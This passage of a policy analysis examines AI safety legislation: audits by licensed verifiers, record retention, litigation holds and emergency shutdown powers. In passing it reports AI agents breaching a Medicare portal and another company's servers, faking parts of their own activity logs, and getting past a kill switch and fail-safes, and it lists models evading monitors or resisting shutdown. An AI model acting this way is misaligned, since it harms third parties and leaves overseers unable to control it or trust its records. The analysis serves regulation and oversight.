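The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers. The biggest ones would also need continuing assessment by an IVO, a private verifier with a government license. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
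| What it examines | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | A verifier with a Commerce Department license |
| How often | Yearly | At least every six months, with an extra report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to officials | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same moment; redacted public copy within 30 days |

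Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, IVOs would both audit large developers' compliance and judge their frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Splitting these jobs lets smaller companies hire an ordinary auditor and makes clear how little a compliance audit can show. If a framework's danger threshold is absurdly high and the developer tests against it faithfully, the auditor should report full compliance, while an IVO should report that the framework is inadequate.

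Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, makes the same distinction in the Washington Examiner piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which calls verification an independent crash test of the product. That comparison slightly overstates what the bill requires. An IVO must propose benchmarks and methods when it applies for its license, but the bill does not require it to run its own tests on each model.

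Auditors and IVOs would both get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The terms are worse for auditors, because a developer may forbid them to take notes, copy anything or work away from its premises. Without notes, an auditor will have trouble defending a finding that the company disputes months later. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

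Requiring IVOs to deliver their reports to the company and to officials at the same time is sensible, because a company that received a damaging report first could press for changes or spend weeks disputing it before any official knew it existed. However, nothing in the bill stops an IVO from showing the company a draft, so the company could apply the same pressure earlier.

Redactions also get more scrutiny in IVO reports. The Commerce Department, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the department then has 30 days to decide. The rules for the compliance audit are unclear. Under one clause, officials get only a redacted copy, even if they ask for the report. Under the bill's general redaction clause, the Commerce Department would get an unredacted version of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

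The bill's weakest part is its protection against financial conflicts of interest. It bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. It has no equivalent clause for IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to Commerce Department rules on funding and independence. An applicant would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a license, but each developer chooses its own IVO and presumably pays it. The market has only about five customers, so an IVO that loses one loses about a fifth of its possible clients, and everyone in the business will know which verifiers are strict.

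Fathom (2026) argues that competition will make verifiers more rigorous, because the government can revoke an IVO's license if its work proves inadequate. The rarity of catastrophes weakens this argument, since a lenient IVO could approve bad safeguards for years before anything exposed it. The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work, and fewer insurers would cover them, without some such protection, but it leaves an IVO with little to lose besides its license.

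The standard IVOs would apply is also looser than it sounds. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The company would collect much of the benefit while other people bore most of the loss.

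The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues report, whereas the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on IVOs. Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem because they do not need repeat business from the companies they test, but they depend on a government that wants to hear the results.

The companies in President Trump's accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors, so some outside auditing should begin before any of these bills could pass. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the accord by the end of January. The FRONTIER Act's first compliance audits would be due a year after enactment, and its IVO assessments a year after the Commerce Department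 licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on a client.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that the result depends heavily on which test the court applies. The most lenient test, from the *Zauderer* case, lets a government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information that reasonably relates to a substantial public interest, unless the burden is undue. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Both tests apply only to commercial speech. For other speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

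In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state requirement that social media companies report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that the state could make companies disclose their existing policies. The same court blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law required businesses to give opinions on what was harmful.

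By this reasoning, a published framework is fairly safe from legal challenge because it is close to an existing policy. The risk assessments are more vulnerable, because a company could argue that SB 53 makes it give an opinion, in the state's own terms, on whether its product might kill more than 50 people. California's best reply is probably that the developer reports the results of its own tests against its own thresholds, and that nobody tells it what to conclude. Courts have been inconsistent about scientific disagreement, and experts disagree about the danger of frontier AI. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from cell phones, but courts have struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger.

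The first court test concerns training data, not safety. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they trained on, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces parts of his decision. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he also warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

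xAI appealed. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), it filed its opening brief on 15 May. Attorney General Rob Bonta answered in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. A supporting brief in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) asks the court to go further than Bernal did and apply *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

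Even if California wins, the requirement to submit confidential summaries could remain in doubt. Bernal argued that disclosure helps customers choose between products, but customers can't buy a model that never leaves the company. Confidentiality may not protect the requirement either, since it didn't protect the child-safety law, under which companies gave their assessments to the state on request and not to the public. Audit requirements seem more likely to survive a challenge because opening records to an inspector is mostly conduct, although publishing the audit report is speech.

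xAI also objected that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he found no showing that xAI's datasets or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. This objection is weaker against SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which let developers redact trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt the IVO material that the Commerce Department holds from freedom-of-information requests.

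### Preemption

Developers would rather follow one disclosure law than fifty, and Congress can override state laws. Its first proposals to do so covered far more than safety reports. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A draft of the Great American AI Act then proposed a three-year version in June 2026. According to Saxena, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, including AB 2013 and parts of California's watermarking statute, but not state rules on how people use AI.

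Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that the industry would almost certainly use the draft's preemption clause in court to get state measures struck down (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that the clause made it harmful on balance.

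The industry's case rests on the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The count covers AI legislation of every kind, but only three states have frontier-safety laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that can comply with one of them can therefore meet most of the requirements of the others.

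The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited preemption of state law to the subjects the bill itself covers, but the word "new" in its ban on "new substantive obligations" could have caused years of litigation. A court might have read "new" as exempting existing state laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

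Trahan's November revision would let state laws that are more protective stand. Because California has just set up its own framework for IVOs, this could create two parallel systems for audits. A developer might need both a state-approved verifier and a federally licensed one to examine the same safeguards, and the two might disagree. Using both would be expensive for the developer, but a public disagreement between them would tell outsiders more than a single report that the developer was happy with.

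## Duties to preserve evidence

Auditors and investigators can examine only records that still exist. If a tester mentions a worrying result on a call and never writes it down, or the company's software deletes the transcript after 30 days, the developer can't report the finding and nobody can subpoena it. This can happen without any intent to hide the result, because companies routinely delete old messages and logs to save money and limit the damage from a leak.

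OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal only by searching old logs weeks later. If the company had deleted those logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found the breach.

Investigators need several kinds of records to reconstruct an incident like this. Test transcripts show the prompts and the model's replies, and agent logs show which commands an agent ran and which servers it contacted. With the model weights, investigators can rerun the same model instead of relying on the next version, which may behave differently. Internal risk memos show what the company believed beforehand, and drafts can show that it knew more than it published. If a biologist writes in a draft that a test was too short to be informative and the final version omits that sentence, the draft may be the only record of the objection.

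Even a full set of agent logs may not be enough to establish what caused an incident. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, Thubron reports that some sceptics blamed the Hugging Face attack on sloppy engineering, not on an AI escaping of its own volition. To determine the cause, investigators would need to know how OpenAI had set up the sandbox that week. They would also need network records that the agents could not edit, since the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

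### Retention periods in the AI laws and bills

Most retention periods for AI developers are five years. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for at least five years, as LexBlog explains. The FRONTIER Act entries below follow the July bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website. Trahan's November revision may change them, but Broadband Breakfast reported that its text had not been released a week after she published a summary.

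| Instrument | What the developer must keep | For how long | Penalty for failing to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unredacted versions of documents it publishes with redactions | At least five years | None named |
| FRONTIER Act, redactions | The information it redacted | At least five years from publication | Up to $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | The unredacted audit report | As long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years | Up to $1 million per day |
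| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | The unredacted report and supporting materials; the IVO must keep them too | At least five years from the end of the assessment | No fine, but a court can order compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years | No separate fine; the AI Office can fine breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model weights and telemetry, after an emergency order | No period stated | Up to $20 million per day |

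Five years is long enough for many lawsuits, since the federal government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. The bigger problem is that most of the American rules cover finished documents but not the evidence behind them. If a developer ran a test, disliked the result and left it out of every report, these rules would not normally require it to keep the transcript. New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. That requirement does not appear to have survived the later rewrite, which brought the act close to California's law.

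The FRONTIER Act's rule on IVO assessments covers supporting materials, but it applies only to the few largest developers. The bill also does not list breaking this rule among the violations that carry a fine. The US Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but an order would do little once materials had been deleted. An IVO risks more than a developer, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke its license if it found that the IVO had broken the rule.

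The bill does less to preserve the evidence behind an ordinary compliance audit. The developer must keep the audit report until five years after it no longer has "a frontier model" deployed. Read literally, that means any frontier model, so a developer that always had one deployed would have to keep every audit report indefinitely. But nobody has to keep the auditor's working papers, and the developer may forbid the auditor to retain any material.

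SB 53's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, does not mention failure to keep records either. However, California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to keep test logs for three years, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. The law doesn't require any company to make such a promise.

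Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) expressly requires a company to keep model weights. Once the Department of Homeland Security issues an emergency order, the company must preserve the weights and telemetry (data about how the system has been running) "as soon as practicable". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the reason for keeping forensic records is to learn from failures.

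This duty may start too late. The department can issue an order only after it determines that a covered incident has occurred, and the company has 15 days to report one. If the company deletes its logs every week, the most important ones could be gone before the order arrives. The bill forgives technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, but the company can't restore deleted logs without a backup.

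An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model's development or use, but the bill does not expressly require the company to preserve the model. A company could comply with the suspension and still delete the weights, destroying the best evidence of what was wrong with the model. The Secretary could perhaps write a preservation requirement into the order, but it would be safer for the bill to include one.

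A reasonable argument against keeping such weights is that somebody might steal them, since a model dangerous enough to justify an emergency order would be an obvious target. Keeping one encrypted copy offline, perhaps with a regulator holding the key, would reduce the risk without destroying the evidence.

### Litigation holds and obstruction

Older law on destroying evidence applies to AI developers as it does to any company, but mostly only when someone expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

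A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. A litigation hold is an instruction to staff to stop deleting those records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. If a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and the other side can't get the information elsewhere, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

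When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store, Google let employees keep using chats that disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023, Judge James Donato allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

By July at the latest, OpenAI presumably had to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, because its agents had broken into another company's servers and a lawsuit was easy to foresee. It had no such reason to keep the logs of the Medicare run, because it didn't yet know that the run had gone wrong. Litigation holds therefore protect evidence of known incidents much better than evidence of unnoticed ones.

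The main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1519, sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal matter. No investigation has to be under way, because the statute also covers destruction in "contemplation" of a federal matter. If an executive deleted test transcripts to keep them from the Commerce Department, the statute would probably apply even if the department had not yet asked for them.

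The statute also covers any "tangible object", but in *Yates v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court limited this phrase to objects used to record or preserve information. It reversed the conviction of a fisherman who had disposed of undersized grouper. A server that holds transcripts or model weights should qualify.

Intent is hard to prove. A company that deletes all its test logs every 30 days can cite its schedule as the reason, and prosecutors would have to show that someone adopted or followed the schedule to obstruct a federal matter. The statute also covers only federal matters. California separately bans destroying evidence, but a violation is only a misdemeanor, and the person must know that someone is about to produce the material in a trial, inquiry or investigation.

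Congress enacted section 1519 in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The same act requires accountants who audit public companies to keep their papers even if nobody expects an investigation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission set the period at seven years. The commission's rule covers papers that contradict the auditor's final conclusions on significant matters. An accountant who knowingly and willfully breaks the retention rules can go to prison for up to ten years.

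AI safety auditors would benefit from a similar rule. If a junior auditor wrote in a memo that a developer's pathogen test ended too early, and a senior colleague signed a report accepting the result, a rule like the one in Sarbanes–Oxley would require the audit firm to keep the memo. The existing rule covers only financial audits, so it will not apply to the safety auditors that frontier developers must hire by 31 December.

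### The ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to keep far more data than it normally would, as happened in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles, and argued that people who used the chatbot to get around the newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

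OpenAI's policy was to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. The order overrode that policy for a very large number of people unconnected to the case. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements ruled out data retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the general duty to save new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, and to keep saving chats from accounts that the news publishers had flagged. The two sides then disputed how much the publishers could see. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

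A rule on safety evidence could avoid much of this conflict. Testers write most of the prompts in an internal evaluation, so a company can usually keep the transcripts without invading anyone's privacy. Logs of agents that work for customers are harder to keep safely because they may contain passwords or medical files. A developer could keep all of these logs for a few months, then only those that its monitors or outsiders had flagged. It would lose evidence of some incidents that nobody noticed in time, but a few months would have been long enough to find a breach like the one in Australia.

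Duties to preserve evidence can conflict with EU data protection law, which requires companies with European customers to delete personal data they no longer need. A retention duty in EU law can give a company a legal ground for keeping the data, but an American statute or court order alone does not.

### Federal records

Government evaluators in the United States have a broader duty than developers. The Federal Records Act requires agencies both to document their decisions and essential transactions and to keep those documents. A federal record is recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of what the agency did or for the information in it. The format doesn't matter, so a transcript, a spreadsheet of test scores and a chat message can all be records. A CAISI employee who discusses a result on a personal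 messaging app must copy the message to an official account within 20 days.

Under the National Archives' regulations, a draft also counts as a record if its author circulated it for an official purpose, such as approval or comment, and it contains unique information that helps explain the agency's actions. A draft evaluation in which a supervisor crossed out a finding and wrote why should therefore qualify, while a draft that the evaluator never showed anyone usually would not.

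An agency can destroy records only under an approved schedule, which states how long to keep each type of record. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, approves schedules after the public has had a chance to comment. Agencies must keep any record that no schedule covers.

These rules are strict, but enforcement is weak. The act sets no fines. If someone unlawfully destroys or removes records, the head of the agency must notify the Archivist and ask the US Attorney General to sue to recover them. If the agency head fails to ask, the Archivist must do so. The president can dismiss all three. A Commerce Secretary who wanted a CAISI finding destroyed would also be responsible for reporting its destruction. A separate criminal statute punishes willful destruction of federal records with up to three years in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

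Outsiders can do little to enforce the Federal Records Act. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private parties can't sue under the act to recover records. The federal appeals court in Washington later let them challenge an agency's recordkeeping rules, or sue to make officials refer a case to the Attorney General. In either kind of suit, the records may be gone before a judge rules.

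In March 2025 senior US officials used a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen. Some of the messages were set to disappear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who took part, was also the acting Archivist because President Trump had dismissed the Archivist the month before. A federal judge later ordered steps to save the messages that still existed, but did not order officials to recover those already deleted.

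It is less clear whether the act covers results that CAISI's staff see on a company's own systems under a testing agreement. The staff's notes, emails and reports are almost certainly federal records, because federal employees made them at work. A transcript on the company's server is less certain to be one. If CAISI's staff typed the prompts, they arguably made part of the transcript, but if the company ran the test while they watched, the agency neither made the transcript nor received it.

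The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), about data from a federally funded study that had linked a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. The government had a right to obtain the raw data but had never exercised it. The Court held that the data were not "agency records" under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government documents. It drew on the definition of a record in federal records law, so a right to look at a company's transcripts probably would not make them federal records under that law either.

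This would also limit what the government keeps under the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Department access on request to the materials supporting an IVO's report. Those materials would fall under the Federal Records Act only if the department copied them. This issue would arise far more often under the SAFE AI Act, which would embed government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues.

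CAISI could solve most of the problem if its testing agreements entitled it to a copy of every transcript. Companies may resist because copies held by the government are subject to public access requests, although trade secrets are exempt. They may also ask CAISI to delete its copies when testing ends. CAISI should refuse, because an agreement with a company can't replace the Archivist's approval.

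## Duties to act on a finding

A developer that tests a model thoroughly, keeps every transcript and publishes an alarming result can still release the model. California's SB 53 prohibits the release only if the developer's own safety plan rules it out. Bills in Congress would require developers to answer an assessor's criticisms, get approval before release or shut a model down when ordered to.

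### Following one's own plan

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 60 per cent on a virology test, then releases one that scored 70. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity. He would have to convince a court that a breach was more likely than not, the usual civil standard, and either side could appeal. SB 53 sets no deadline for this process and provides only for a fine, so the developer could keep selling the model throughout.

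The result also depends on how the developer words its promise. If the framework says only that the company will "consider" delaying such a model, executives can consider a delay and still release it. A developer can also raise its threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million for each day it violated its own framework, and a court could order the developer to comply. The July bill text requires the framework to explain how the developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but specifies no result that would rule out a release. Hashim and colleagues point out that Trahan's revision also contains no binding federal safety standards.

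### Answering an assessor

The largest developers would also have to respond when their licensed verifier, the IVO, uses its professional judgment to recommend corrective actions. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The Commerce Department would have to receive the opinion within 30 days of the developer getting the original report. If new information overturns an earlier assessment, the developer would have seven days to respond and 21 to report to the department.

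No clause plainly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. A developer that replied on time that it would do nothing would apparently have complied. It could be liable for up to $1 million a day for failing to reply or misleading the department, but not for leaving the problem unfixed. The bill gives developers no appeal against an IVO's opinion, though they have little need for one if they can ignore the opinion.

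The drafters may have meant to go further, since the bill mentions "corrective action obligations" and tells the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". The department could try to use the second phrase to make some repairs compulsory, but it may refer only to IVOs correcting their own work. The department would have a clearer power to order an extra assessment to check whether a developer had made the repairs.

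The bill normally requires the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO keeps its license if it can show that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's inaction was to blame.

This exception usefully rewards IVOs for putting bad news in writing. Without it, an IVO could lose its license because of an uncooperative client, so it would have a reason to drop the developers that most needed oversight.

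But the exception also gives IVOs a reason to warn about everything. Listing a defect protects an IVO if that defect later causes trouble, and it is safer to recommend an expensive remedy than a cheap one that might prove inadequate. A developer that receives 60 recommendations may then miss the three that matter. Requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations by urgency would help. The IVO's license is also equally safe whether the developer fixes the problem or ignores the warning, so the IVO gains little by pressing for the repair and may lose the client.

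If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, even if it has already issued a written warning, or risk losing its license.

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer, who would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model.

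The American AI Security Act sounds similar but treats government delay in the opposite way. According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to release it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few reviewers would let models through by default.

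Approval before release can also come too late. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so an approval rule limited to releases would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards before internal use as well as before release. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

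A developer could challenge the government's refusal in federal court unless Congress provided otherwise. The judge would normally ask whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the model was safe.

### Orders to restrict or shut down a model

The government needs a different power when a model turns out to be dangerous during training or after release. The table compares two American bills with Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The details of the AI Kill Switch Act come mainly from Thubron.

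| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | European Commission |
| Ground for the order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A covered incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
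| How fast | Takes effect when the developer receives it | After the department determines that an incident has occurred | No fixed deadline; the Commission may hold talks with the developer first |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court after a final order | Within 48 hours | EU courts |
| In force during appeal? | Yes, unless the court suspends a final order | Yes | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
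| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million per day; up to ten years in prison if willful | $20 million per day | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act on a forecast. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present or near, but the harm arguably does not. Read literally, this definition would cover a model that creates a material risk today of a disaster in five years, though a court might well insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

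The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. He must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing he must share the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

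A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly if he makes a new finding each time. Courts can review a provisional order only once a final order has replaced it. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but the exception might not cover a company that accused the Secretary of punishing it for its political speech.

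Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, so a company can't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

The daily fines may not deter the most successful companies. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from one system would lose less by paying than by shutting the system down. The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, but the threat of prison would probably matter more to the executives making the decision.

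A shutdown order also works only if the company can shut the model down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it manually. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, with rules due 90 days after enactment.

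### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models offline without using any of these powers. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a letter from five senators, published in August by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone within hours.

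Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. The Act also exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so Anthropic could probably have sued only on narrow grounds, such as a constitutional violation.

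The government did not publish its evidence. Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter, which cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic said the concern was jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If that is right, the same evidence would have justified controls on those companies too.

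Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The agency seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The article describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

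Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The senators asked what legal authority the government relies on when it tells a developer to change a model under threat of export controls, and how it records those demands.

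The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented any of this. It would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter that cited foreign intelligence services instead could fall outside that limit. If Lutnick had used a provisional order, the 18 days would have ended before any court could review it. But he would have had to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

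### Arbitrary orders and ignored findings

The Mythos episode supports the objection that officials with the power to halt models would use it arbitrarily or for political reasons. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. There is no public proof of this, but secret evidence and private negotiations make it hard to rule out. The senators add that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models.

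But officials did all this without a dedicated statute. If lawmakers refused to pass one, officials would still have export law, which lets them act privately and with little judicial review. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

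The FRONTIER Act only partly meets that standard. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule him. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if he has already published relevant methods, so he could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

Under a bill proposed by Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department would have to bring its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt a release. This would protect much better against political misuse, but it could be slow, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. A reasonable compromise would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for a longer halt.

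Politics can also keep officials from acting when they should. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he sees as driving the stock market. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but the Secretary would have no duty to answer, and nobody else in the federal government could restrict the model on that ground. Requiring the Secretary to give Congress written reasons for refusing would at least make a referral harder to ignore.

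Supporters of stronger powers reply that reporting changes little if nobody can act on the reports. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). This argument somewhat understates what public reports can do, because customers can leave a company over what it reports, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses incidents that the company disclosed.

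The reply is much stronger for confidential findings. If a developer told California's Office of Emergency Services in its quarterly summary that an internal model had started evading its monitors, customers would not know, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the company from using the model. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom has recommended would fill this gap. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's plan would also require kill switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

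## What mandatory reporting did in other industries, and whether it discourages testing

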